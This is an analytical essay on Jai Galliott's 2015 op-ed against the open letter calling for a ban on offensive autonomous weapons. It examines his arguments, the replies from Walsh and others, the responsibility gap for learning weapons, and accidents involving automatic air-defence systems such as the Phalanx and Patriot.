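# Jai Galliott's 2015 op-ed against a ban on killer robots

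## The open letter of July 2015 and Galliott's reply

*Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* is a short opinion article by Jai Galliott, an Australian military ethicist. It came out at the end of July 2015 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Galliott was answering an open letter from the same week, in which researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He thought a ban was a mistake and asked for regulation instead.

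An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone that someone launches over an area, and that then finds and attacks whatever matches a stored description, fits this definition, but a remotely piloted drone does not, because its pilot decides when to fire. Campaigners and newspapers call autonomous weapons "killer robots". Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, object to the phrase because it suggests a machine with an intention to kill, and point out that nobody speaks of a "killer missile".

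Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. The fourth protocol bans blinding lasers. Governments had met on the subject in Geneva in April 2015. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), they were to decide on 13 November whether to continue and deepen the talks. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

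Under a ban, states agree to give up a class of weapon altogether. Regulation keeps the weapon lawful but sets conditions, such as where and against what commanders may use it, who must supervise it, and what tests it must pass first. In practice, a ban on all weapons that lack a certain safeguard has much the same effect as a rule requiring that safeguard, and the ban proposed in the open letter is partly of this kind.

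### What the letter asked for

GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) reported that the idea for the letter came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, hosts the text.

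The Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter, a small helicopter with four rotors, that searches for people who meet pre-set criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The signatories expected the deployment of autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades".

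Ganascia and colleagues trace the letter's definition to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, which covers any weapon that, "once activated", can pick and attack its targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The directive also counts systems that a human supervises and can override. The letter leaves out the words "once activated" and "further". Since somebody builds, programs and launches every weapon, the letter's definition, read literally, fits none of them, and Galliott exploits this in his first argument. Ganascia and colleagues also complain that the signatories never say which criteria the quadcopter would apply. A criterion such as "target is moving" needs no AI, whereas picking out a particular person who is trying to hide is much harder to automate.

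The signatories want a ban to prevent a global arms race in AI weapons. They consider this more important than whether replacing soldiers with machines would save those soldiers' lives or make going to war easier. If any major military power pushes ahead, they write, an arms race is "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no expensive or hard-to-get raw materials, so the signatories expect all significant military powers to mass-produce them cheaply, making them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would eventually reach the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find them ideal for assassinating opponents, subduing a population or killing the members of one ethnic group. The signatories therefore conclude that the race would not benefit humanity.

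The argument depends mainly on two claims, that a single power's advance would set off an arms race and that a ban would stop it. The signatories argue for neither at any length. For the second, they cite as precedents the support of chemists and biologists for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and of physicists for those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Walsh went further in the article in The Conversation that announced the letter. He granted that a ban would not keep the technology from existing, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. But he expected a ban to create enough stigma to keep regular armed forces away from such weapons, and to leave terrorists with nothing to buy, so that they would have to develop their own. This last point fits poorly with the Kalashnikov argument, because having to develop their own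 would be only a modest obstacle if the weapons are as cheap and easy to make as that argument claims.

The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories define neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control", though both terms narrow the ban. "Offensive" apparently excludes weapons such as the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. "Meaningful human control" means, roughly, that people keep a real say over the use of force. Article 36, a British non-profit group, coined the phrase in 2013, and it caught on among critics of autonomous weapons before anyone had agreed on what it meant. "We all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?" asked Heather Roff, a scholar who signed the letter, in Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. The wording also doesn't specify whether the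 ban would cover research and manufacture or only use, and readers that summer interpreted it differently.

When the letter was released, Walsh counted more than 1,000 researchers among its signatories. A day later Max Tegmark, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others had signed. By 15 January 2016 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other endorsers, and the total on the institute's page later reached 34,378. Well-known signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Galliott wrote of "more than 12,000 prominent people", which fits Tegmark's total. But most of those people were not AI researchers, and most can hardly have been prominent, since the institute invited any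 supporter to sign.

### Galliott's earlier work and his change of mind

Galliott was a former Royal Australian Navy officer and, according to Gizmodo Australia, a Research Fellow in Indo-Pacific Defence at UNSW, where Walsh also taught. He called himself a robotics researcher, but Walsh called him a philosopher, which fits his main publication better. That book, *Military Robots: Mapping the Moral Landscape* (2015), shares its title with his doctoral thesis at Macquarie University. In the thesis abstract, Galliott (2014) wrote that robots may need to play "a much more limited combat role than often thought".

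Tim McFarland's (2017) review of Galliott's book, also titled *Military Robots*, summarizes its argument. McFarland was a doctoral candidate at Melbourne Law School who worked on the law of autonomous weapons. Galliott starts from a social contract in which citizens hand their security to the state, the state hands most of that task to its armed forces, and the armed forces owe it to everyone to do the job while losing as few lives and using as few resources as possible. He argues that the state therefore has a duty to use unmanned systems where they do the job better. McFarland thought this part needed more defense because the book does not answer the standard criticisms of social contract theory.

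Most of the book then gives reasons for restraint, which Galliott draws from just war theory, the body of principles about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. He worries that unmanned systems let states shift the risks of war onto others, sometimes civilians. He makes what McFarland calls a strong case that drone strikes in the Middle East may be working against a lasting peace, and raises the possibility that they create more terrorists than they kill. But he already sides with defenders of autonomous weapons in rejecting the responsibility gap, the idea that a machine could cause a wrongful death for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

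McFarland praised the book for avoiding the partisanship common in the field, but in the op-ed Galliott calls the signatories "scaremongers" and their letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He says that he spent much of his career "fuelling the very scare campaign" he now opposes, and the words about his own writing link to the publisher's page for *Military Robots*. He adds that he was among the hundreds of early supporters of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association that Noel Sharkey and other academics founded in 2009, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began its work in 2013.

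Galliott withdrew his support for the campaign, but the book's conclusions, which McFarland reports as caution and further regulation, are compatible with the regulation he asks for in the op-ed. In both, he holds that humans remain responsible. The op-ed omits the book's long list of dangers, including the transfer of risk to civilians and drone strikes that create enemies, and Galliott gives no reason for thinking those worries were wrong.

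### The four arguments

He offers the signatories four things to consider:

- No robot can really kill without human intervention, because people design and program it and a commander, a military force and a government decide to use it.
- Weapons that fit the letter's definition already exist, such as the Australian Navy's close-in weapon systems (automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship), and nobody objects to them because they operate where civilians are hardly ever at risk.
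- What really worries many of the signatories is sentient robots, and there will never be any.
- UN bans are "virtually useless", since "bad guys" do not obey them.

Galliott closes by inviting the signatories to join him in calling for "more effective and practical regulation" of weapons that he regards as only highly automated. He does not describe that regulation. He comes closest in the passage on naval guns, where he asks why existing laws, which confine such weapons to narrow circumstances, would not be enough.

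The word "welcome" appears in the title but not in the text, and Galliott does not explain what autonomous weapons would be good for, apart from remarking that close-in weapon systems give ships a last defence against missiles. His four arguments, if they succeed, show that a ban is confused or futile, and a reader could accept all of them and still regret that the weapons exist. He could have made a positive argument from the social contract in his own book, but he did not use it.

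Galliott also never discusses the arms race. He writes of "a total ban on killer robots" and doesn't mention that the letter asks for a ban on offensive weapons only. That omission makes his example of the naval gun look more damaging than it is, at least if the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is sound.

### Reprints, Walsh's answer and the letter's other critics

Phys.org, a science news site, carried the article on 30 July 2015. Gizmodo Australia and the business site SmartCompany also reprinted it, and on 2 August the South African site BusinessTech ran it under a new title, *We should embrace 'killer robots'* (2015). The Conversation lets other sites republish its articles under an open licence, so the reprints are weak evidence of how persuasive editors or readers found this one.

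The op-ed's most direct effect was a reply from one of the letter's organisers. In *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, published on 14 August, Walsh (2015) said he was pleased to read Galliott's recommendation, though he disagreed "profoundly". In the full text at The Conversation, he disputed the four arguments in turn and said their central weakness was that they did not answer the concern about an arms race. He is right about this, but he is less exact when he says Galliott welcomes *offensive* autonomous weapons, since Galliott never distinguishes between offensive and defensive ones.

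Some other critics of the letter that summer made the positive case that Galliott left out. Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, had already opposed a pre-emptive ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. His answer to the letter came out on 29 July, and Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes it at length. Ackerman thinks that nobody can prevent armed robots from existing and wants engineers to make them ethical. He argues that a robot's sensors could establish whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it at the robot or has fired it, and that the robot could follow rules of engagement at least as well as a soldier does. He compares this with self-driving cars, where a car that is only 5 percent safer than its owner's driving is still the better choice. He suggests that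 we are obliged to build armed robots if they can reduce casualties.

Ackerman takes the letter's main assumption to be that robots would cause more *unintended* deaths than soldiers. The signatories don't assume this. They fear deliberate killing by people who would have no use for an ethical robot, and better target recognition would help those people too. Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, objected instead that Ackerman had ignored the words "beyond meaningful human control" and considered only machines that stay within their programming. On 5 August, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took a position close to Ackerman's. He called an outright ban premature because he believed such systems might reduce civilian casualties (Georgia Tech, 2015).

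Sean Welsh, who writes on robot ethics, refused to sign because he read the letter as telling AI researchers to keep away from military work. In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, published in The Conversation, he argues that they should instead read the Australian Defence Force manual, find out which duties of service personnel a machine could perform, and try to build machines that weigh moral considerations in combat. Governments could then base policy on experimental results. He says the letter leaves out serious worries, including whether a robot can tell a civilian from a fighter and who answers for its mistakes. He also notes the letter's use of the word "offensive" and guesses that campaigners knew NATO members and other states had spent billions on defensive systems and would never agree to give them up.

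Tom Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford and former Royal Marines commando, engaged most closely with the arms-race argument. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, he agreed that the world would be better without these weapons. But he replied that war does not benefit humanity either, and it does not follow that a country is wrong to prepare for one. He also used the Kalashnikov comparison to support developing the weapons, arguing that an official responsible for arming American infantry in the late 1940s, who saw that cheap and effective rifles were coming, had good reason to develop one. Simpson attributed to politics much of the Kalashnikov's spread that the signatories attributed to its low price. On his account, it spread largely because the Soviet Union armed insurgents with it, and after the Soviet collapse those stocks turned up in failed states.

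Simpson thought a ban might hold for advanced weapons, which need visible factories and test programmes, but not for weapons a person can build in a basement. He also rejected the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, because defending against a swarm of small armed drones would take another swarm. Instead of a ban, he wanted serious work on domestic and international arms control. Part of his criticism depends on reading the letter as a demand that only Western governments, firms and universities restrain themselves. Walsh had presented it as an appeal to the United Nations, but its text never mentions the UN, so Simpson's misreading, if it is one, is understandable.

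By the autumn, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had used the letter as the starting point for *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, a debate among authors from Brazil, India and the United States. Galliott's choice between a ban and regulation was by then a standard way to frame the subject, and had been before he wrote. *The Diplomat* published "'Killer Robots' Need Regulation, Not a Ban" in February 2015, according to the bibliography in CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project*.

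## Human responsibility and the fear of thinking robots

Galliott's case against a ban starts from the view that people are responsible whenever a robot kills, and that no robot will ever really think. If both claims are true and bear on the letter as he supposes, the signatories want to ban something that doesn't exist.

### Two senses of "human intervention"

Galliott first argues that no robot kills without human intervention, because people build every autonomous system, even one that learns, and people decide to use it. He counts both as ways of intervening in what the weapon does. He concludes that a ban on weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention" would cover no weapons.

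Nobody disputes that people build and deploy these weapons, so the argument depends on whether that counts as intervening in a killing. It does in a broad sense, but in a narrow sense people intervene only if they take part when the weapon picks its target, for instance by approving the shot or calling it off. Galliott means the broad sense, because he says there is a human in the loop even though he grants that people need not oversee a lethal system while it is in use. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the philosophical debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems, cites a 2012 US defense task force that took a similarly broad view and saw "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous sailors".

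The letter uses "intervening" in the narrow sense. Its exceptions for cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones would be pointless if designing and launching a weapon already counted as intervening. Somebody also built the armed quadcopter in the letter's example and chose the criteria it uses to search for people. The signatories object to the lack of human involvement after that point.

Galliott's argument therefore does not refute the letter. It also conflicts with his next argument, that navies already have guns that fit the letter's definition. No weapon fits that definition in the broad sense, so he has to switch to the narrow sense to say that the guns do. The broad sense would also make a ban on landmines incoherent, because people design, manufacture and lay them, yet such a ban is coherent. This leaves his complaint about the letter's drafting, which the words "once activated"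 and "further" would have resolved, and his claim about responsibility, which deserves more attention.

### The Samsung sentry gun

Walsh replied in The Conversation that the first argument is false. His counterexample was the SGR-A1, a stationary gun with cameras that Samsung Techwin developed for South Korea. Walsh said that it was in use in the demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas, and that in its automatic mode it would identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raised their hands in surrender.

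The evidence that Samsung's sentry robot could fire by itself is weak. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, states that either a soldier or the robot can fire the gun, but gives no source. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) cites that report as evidence of an automatic mode, along with press coverage and a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team. Yoo said that a human should make "the ultimate decision about shooting", and Velez-Green infers that the robot could make that decision. But Yoo could have said the same about a gun that cannot fire by itself. Samsung Techwin denied in 2007 and 2010 that the robot could do so. Velez-Green concludes that we cannot be sure, and adds that neither the company nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode.

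Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against such weapons and had no reason to play the gun down, called it a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon and wrote that it fires "if a human grants the command". Samsung Techwin's sales brochure, *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems*, advertises automatic target tracking but leaves firing to a remote operator. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, warned the intruder and decided whether to shoot.

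Walsh's other details are doubtful too. SIPRI says that the gun never stood in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, and that South Korea's army tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq. By 2017 the gun was out of service. Velez-Green, however, mentions reports of working units in the DMZ. He puts the machine gun's range at 800 metres and the cameras' range at two miles by day, so Walsh's figure of four kilometres looks wrong for either.

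The Super aEgis II, another South Korean gun, would have been a better example for Walsh. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to do everything from detecting a person to firing by itself. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to shoot. It kept a fully autonomous mode, but says all its customers use the one with the password. Autonomous weapons may since have been used in combat. Oimann cites a UN panel's report that Kargu-2 drones in Libya may have hunted down retreating soldiers without a data link to an operator.

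Even a well-documented automatic mode would refute Galliott only in the narrow sense. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat anyone in the DMZ as an enemy, which is the kind of human decision Galliott has in mind. On this point, Galliott and Walsh are arguing about different things.

### Who answers for a machine that learns

When Galliott asks whether we should "overlook" the commander and the government, he suggests a better argument, that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. The opposing view goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But a machine that uses neural networks or genetic algorithms can change its own rules with experience, and then neither of them can predict its behaviour. Matthias concludes that we cannot fairly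 blame them. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft directed by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The programmers could not foresee what the system would do after learning. The commanding officer ordered its use but did not choose the target. The machine did, but blaming or punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow compares it with a child soldier, who acts too independently for an adult to bear the full responsibility, but not independently enough to bear it alone. He thinks that somebody must be able to answer for deaths in a just war, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

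In the op-ed, Galliott mentions this middle case only in parentheses, describing a robot "too autonomous to hold a human responsible" but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. He groups it with the thinking robots he says will never exist. This is a mistake, because Matthias's argument applies to any machine whose makers can't predict what it will learn, even if the machine isn't conscious or especially clever.

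His book gives a fuller answer. McFarland reports that Galliott agrees that just war theory requires somebody to be accountable, but bases responsibility on the capacity to foresee and prevent harm rather than on blame after the event. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an exchange with the philosopher of science John Forge, Galliott quotes the book's claim that arms companies are "in a unique position" to anticipate the risks of learning systems. They may not know what a weapon will learn, but they can limit it or decline to build it. Because companies sometimes put profit before morality, he also assigns some responsibility to the governments that regulate them.

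McFarland found it contentious that the book's theory places responsibility on "agents of war, whether human, machine, or some combination thereof". This fits badly with the op-ed, which traces all responsibility back to people. By 2021 Galliott himself thought machines were unlikely to be morally responsible in the near term.

The main difficulty is that Galliott appeals to duties people have in advance, while Matthias and Sparrow ask who answers for a harm that has already happened. Oimann makes this objection to several philosophers who make the same appeal. A manufacturer's duty to make a weapon safe cannot replace the user's responsibility for what the weapon does. She grants that autonomous weapons blur the line between the two, since developers now make some of the targeting decisions that soldiers used to make. But somebody still has to show how this makes a developer responsible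 for a particular death. Tracing the machine's behaviour back to its programmers shows only that they helped to cause the death, and people can cause harm without being to blame for it.

Galliott also argues that Sparrow overlooks "the huge human element in even the most autonomous systems available today", and that thought experiments about such weapons create problems that do not exist. This argument may have been fair for the weapons of the time, but it gets weaker as weapons rely more on machine learning, the development Matthias and Sparrow were writing about.

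The open letter doesn't mention the responsibility gap, so even a complete answer to Sparrow would not affect the letter's case. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does use the gap as an argument, and Galliott's theory is a reply to the campaign.

### Galliott and Forge on the designers of weapons

Forge agrees with Galliott that designers are responsible for the weapons they design. He distinguishes an artefact's primary purpose from its derivative and secondary purposes. The primary purpose is whatever the designer made it to do, which for an assault rifle is killing or harming people. Stopping a fight by threatening to shoot is a derivative purpose, because the threat depends on the rifle's power to kill. Putting a flower in the barrel to cheer up a barrack room is a secondary purpose, and the designer is not responsible for it.

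Galliott accepts this scheme and in one respect goes further than Forge. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake or gets out of control, he thinks the designer keeps some responsibility, because she knew this could happen. Forge holds designers responsible for supplying a means to kill, but he holds them responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to expect their weapon to be used in that conflict. For example, he does not hold Paul Mauser responsible for the massacres that German death squads carried out in the Soviet Union with a Mauser carbine designed in 1898.

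They nevertheless reach opposite conclusions. Forge thinks that harming people, or providing the means to do so, is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm. The Soviet factories that made T-34 tanks during the Second World War met this condition, but the tank's designers could not, because others can reuse a design for decades. T-34s later helped crush uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. Forge therefore wants nobody to design weapons of any kind.

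Galliott thinks that people with the skill and money to make weapons safer ought to do so, because less reputable manufacturers will take over the work if careful ones withdraw. He also thinks that AI could prevent some wrongful attacks, for example by recognising a Red Cross symbol and aborting the strike. He later drew on this idea when he proposed weapons that can refuse an order. Forge replies that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. This is their main disagreement, and neither argues for his side at much length.

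Galliott objects that Forge's reasoning would also condemn car designers, since cars kill. Forge has a good answer, which is that cars are not made for killing. Galliott is more persuasive when he argues that Forge's position is too demanding, because it condemns the designer of a defensive weapon however many lives the weapon saves. But he then weakens his own theory of shared responsibility by saying that if the public does not endorse a technology or a war, politicians are responsible and the designer is not.

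The two men's agreement matters more to the argument about a ban than their dispute does. Both hold the designers responsible, yet Forge wants to end weapons research and Galliott wants better weapons. So even if people are always responsible for what autonomous weapons do, a ban isn't necessarily a mistake. States have banned poison gas even though the people who use it are clearly responsible.

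### A case: three farmers

Suppose that an army sends a drone to find enemy fighters around a town. The drone goes on learning in the field. It has passed its tests, the commander has followed the rules, and nobody has been careless. After some weeks it has come to treat running men with long objects as armed, and it kills three farmers who are carrying tools. If a programmer had told it to attack farmers, or the commander had sent it to attack civilians, we would know whom to blame. Oimann calls those easy cases. This is a hard one, and the answers to it differ:

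- Matthias would say that nobody is responsible, because neither the manufacturer nor the army could predict what the drone would learn.
- Sparrow would agree, and would conclude that the army should never have used it.
- Galliott would divide the responsibility among the manufacturer, its designers, the people who deployed the drone and the government that regulates them.
- Forge thinks that the designers did wrong before the drone ever flew. He says that they may also be responsible for these particular deaths, but that his theory adds nothing on that point.
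- Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 argument Oimann summarizes, would ask how reliable the drone had to be. If a bridge collapses in a storm so rare that the engineers did not have to allow for it, nobody need be to blame. If the drone's mistake was as rare as that, the deaths were an accident.

Galliott's answer gives the farmers' families someone to turn to. But the case is awkward for him because his test is whether people could foresee and prevent the harm, and here everyone took reasonable precautions. He can say that they are responsible anyway because they knowingly took the risk of using a weapon that learns, but that brings him close to Forge, who objects to the risk itself. If he instead says that they did all they could, he has no one left to hold responsible.

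*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the US Naval Academy, proposes that institutions assign responsibility in advance, instead of looking for a person at fault, and treat its different forms separately. For example, the manufacturer might have to compensate the families, while the commander loses a promotion and others face criminal penalties. To find a fair division, we should ask which rules we would choose if we didn't know whether we would be the executive, the general or the young lieutenant who launches the drone. The paper contrasts this approach with Galliott's 2015 view of distributed responsibility, which still starts from the moral responsibility of individuals.

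This would give people in every position a reason to be careful, and it fits Galliott's call for regulation because someone has to write the rules. But it may not close Sparrow's gap. Accepting a penalty under fair rules does not make a lieutenant guilty of killing the farmers, and Sparrow wanted someone who really was responsible for their deaths. A more recent reply argues that there is no gap because many people are responsible when AI does harm. That is close to Galliott's position, but it needs an argument that each of these people is responsible for the deaths and did not merely contribute to them.

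### Sentient robots

Galliott also argues that the real motive of many signatories seems to be a fear of sentient robots, meaning robots that have experiences of their own. He says such robots will never exist, and that the argument for a total ban therefore "rests on shaky ground".

Galliott gives no evidence about what the signatories feared. He may have been thinking of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, but an AI system could be dangerous without being sentient. Walsh answered, correctly, that the letter doesn't discuss sentient weapons and that its call for a ban doesn't depend on whether robots ever become sentient. Walsh worried about swarms of armed quadcopters, whose parts were practically on sale in hardware stores, and thought that even "stupid AI" would be very bad in a weapon. In a 2021 essay, Galliott still complained that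 fears about "non-existent sentient robots" were stalling the debate, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' objections, which the essay quotes at length, don't include sentience.

To support the claim that sentient robots are impossible, Galliott mentions the possibility that we have souls, and then "a logical argument" that some brain processes are not computational. He links to a 2014 *New Scientist* report on *Is Consciousness Computable?* by Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014). The paper builds on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it binds information into a whole. An artificial nose might recognise a million smells by looking each one up in a database. Deleting all the other entries would not change its response to chocolate, so its information is not integrated. When a person smells chocolate,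 the experience becomes entangled with her other memories, and no surgeon could cut it out cleanly.

Maguire and colleagues assume that the brain does this without losing information, since otherwise new experiences would keep damaging old memories. They represent the process as a function m, which turns a stimulus together with existing memories, written z, into a new brain state m(z). No two inputs give the same result. They measure information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, written C, and call m integrating if, for any two different inputs z and z′,

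C(m(z′) | m(z)) ≥ C(m(z′)) − C(z′ | z).

The bar means "given". If z and z′ are nearly the same, knowing one brain state barely helps describe the other.

They prove that no computer can carry out such a function. Suppose one could, and let z be a random string of n bits and z′ the same string with its first bit flipped. Anyone who has m(z) can try every possible string until one yields m(z), which must be z, then flip its first bit and apply m to get m(z′). The instructions for this are short and stay the same length however large n is. But if m is integrating, describing m(z′) should still take about n bits even given m(z), which is a contradiction when n is large.

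The proof is simple enough, but applying it to people is a problem. Maguire and colleagues conclude only that *if* "unitary consciousness exists", no computer can model it. Their assumption about memory is doubtful. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Sentient robots not possible according to math proof*, commenters objected that human memories change a little each time we recall them. They also noticed that the word "sentient" came from *New Scientist* and does not appear in the paper. Tononi's theory, which underlies the proof, is also disputed. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cites the paper as an example of speculation that treats the theory as established.

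The proof also does not account for how long a computation takes. Trying every string of even a few hundred bits would take longer than the age of the universe, so a computer could integrate information in a way that nobody could undo in practice. Maguire and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the brain obeys the laws of physics and suggesting that its apparent unity may reflect the limits of the people observing it. On that reading, conscious behaviour is whatever resists "our best attempts at decomposition", and the proof does not rule out such behaviour in a machine.

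Even a sound proof would not help Galliott, because a weapon doesn't need consciousness to select a target. SIPRI describes how Norway's Naval Strike Missile does it. Operators use photographs of ships to make silhouettes and infrared models, which they store in a target library. The missile flies to an assigned area, compares what its infrared sensor detects with the library, identifies the class of ship and follows criteria the operator set beforehand. *Scientific American*'s *Sentient Robots, Conscious Spoons and Other Cheerful Follies* dismisses conscious machines as readily as Galliott does, but grants that engineers can "unquestionably" build intelligent ones.

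Galliott conflates sentience with intelligence when he moves from "sentient" robots to "truly intelligent" and "thinking" ones. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and nobody had to establish whether they were conscious first. Galliott had also conceded in his first argument that machines seem capable of "creative solutions to killing people". Many critics of these weapons worry that the machines understand too little. SIPRI notes that the Korean sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't tell a soldier from a civilian.

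## Existing automatic weapons and the record of UN bans

Galliott bases his two remaining arguments on precedent. He says that navies have long used guns that fit the letter's definition without anyone objecting, and that past bans have achieved almost nothing.

### How a close-in weapon system works

Galliott presumably means the Phalanx, a gun that Australian warships carry. It has six rotating barrels and fires thousands of rounds a minute at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences.

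A search radar sweeps the air around the ship and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever it detects. A computer then applies a few fixed tests, such as whether the object is approaching the ship, whether its speed is within certain limits and whether its course would bring it close enough to hit. If the object meets these tests, a second radar locks on to it and the computer works out where to aim. The gun opens fire at a range of roughly a mile. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, so the computer can measure how far the bullets miss and correct the aim. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops firing and the search begins again.

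A missile flying at nearly the speed of sound covers the last mile in about five seconds, so a sailor has no time to check each step. Beforehand, the crew sets the limits, chooses between automatic and manual mode, and can order the gun to hold fire. The crew also has to keep friendly aircraft clear, because the Phalanx selects targets by their movement alone and does not check for the radio signal that military aircraft use to identify themselves.

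Galliott calls the risk of killing a civilian "virtually nil" because navies use these guns far out at sea and only against objects that approach in a hostile way, usually descending fast towards the ship. Hardly anything civilian behaves like that. The argument is weaker for later versions of the Phalanx, which can also shoot at helicopters and small boats, because fishermen also use small boats.

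### Accidents with automatic air defences

Phalanx guns have nevertheless hit the wrong thing several times. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a missile at the American battleship *Missouri*. The *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett*, sailing nearby, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the *Missouri* but killed nobody. No one on the *Jarrett* chose that target, but the crew had left the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship close by.

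In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target over the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx gun had tracked the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

The accidents with the Patriot were worse. The Patriot is a land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles over a much longer range. On 23 March 2003, near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, an American battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery. The crew checked for an identification signal, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators reported that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly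 and trust the system. On 2 April another crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile. A commander ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without meaning to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at once, killing the pilot of an American F/A-18.

None of these accidents killed a civilian, so they don't refute Galliott, who was writing about civilians. But the machines were poor at telling a threat from a friend, which suggests that civilians have been safe mainly because they were somewhere else. The accidents also cast doubt on the idea that a human decision is enough of a safeguard, because the officer on the *Yūgiri* and the crew that shot down the Tornado both decided to fire.

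People, not machines, made the deadliest mistake of this kind at sea. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards the ship, which is close to Galliott's description of a hostile approach, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. Automation might have helped here, though the case also shows that civilians can be nearby even at sea.

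### Offensive and defensive weapons

Walsh replied in The Conversation that citing the Phalanx misses the point because it is defensive, and the signatories "have nothing against defensive weapons". He also replied that it doesn't matter whether the weapons already exist, because states have banned existing weapons before. Armies had antipersonnel mines long before the 1997 treaty against them, and China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the ban on them took effect in 1998.

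The second reply is correct, but it answers only half of the argument. Galliott also argued that the existing weapons are acceptable, so a definition that covers them is too broad. Walsh needs the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons to answer this half. Galliott did overstate how acceptable the existing weapons were. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that such systems deserved further study, partly because critics doubted how well people could supervise them.

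That distinction is hard to apply once the gun leaves the ship. In 2005 the US Army began mounting Phalanx guns on trailers to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. The gun was as defensive as it had been at sea, but it endangered more people, because bullets that missed would have come down on houses in Baghdad instead of in the water. The army therefore used ammunition that blows itself up in flight.

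An army could take the same gun into a contested town, point it down a street and set it to fire at any vehicle that approaches a checkpoint above a certain speed. The soldiers at the checkpoint would call this defence, but an ambulance or a fleeing family may drive as fast as a car bomb, and if the army is an invader, the gun also helps it hold the town. Walsh used the Samsung sentry gun to show that robots already kill without human intervention. Yet a stationary gun that guards a border is about as defensive as a weapon can be, so a ban that spares all defensive weapons would not cover it.

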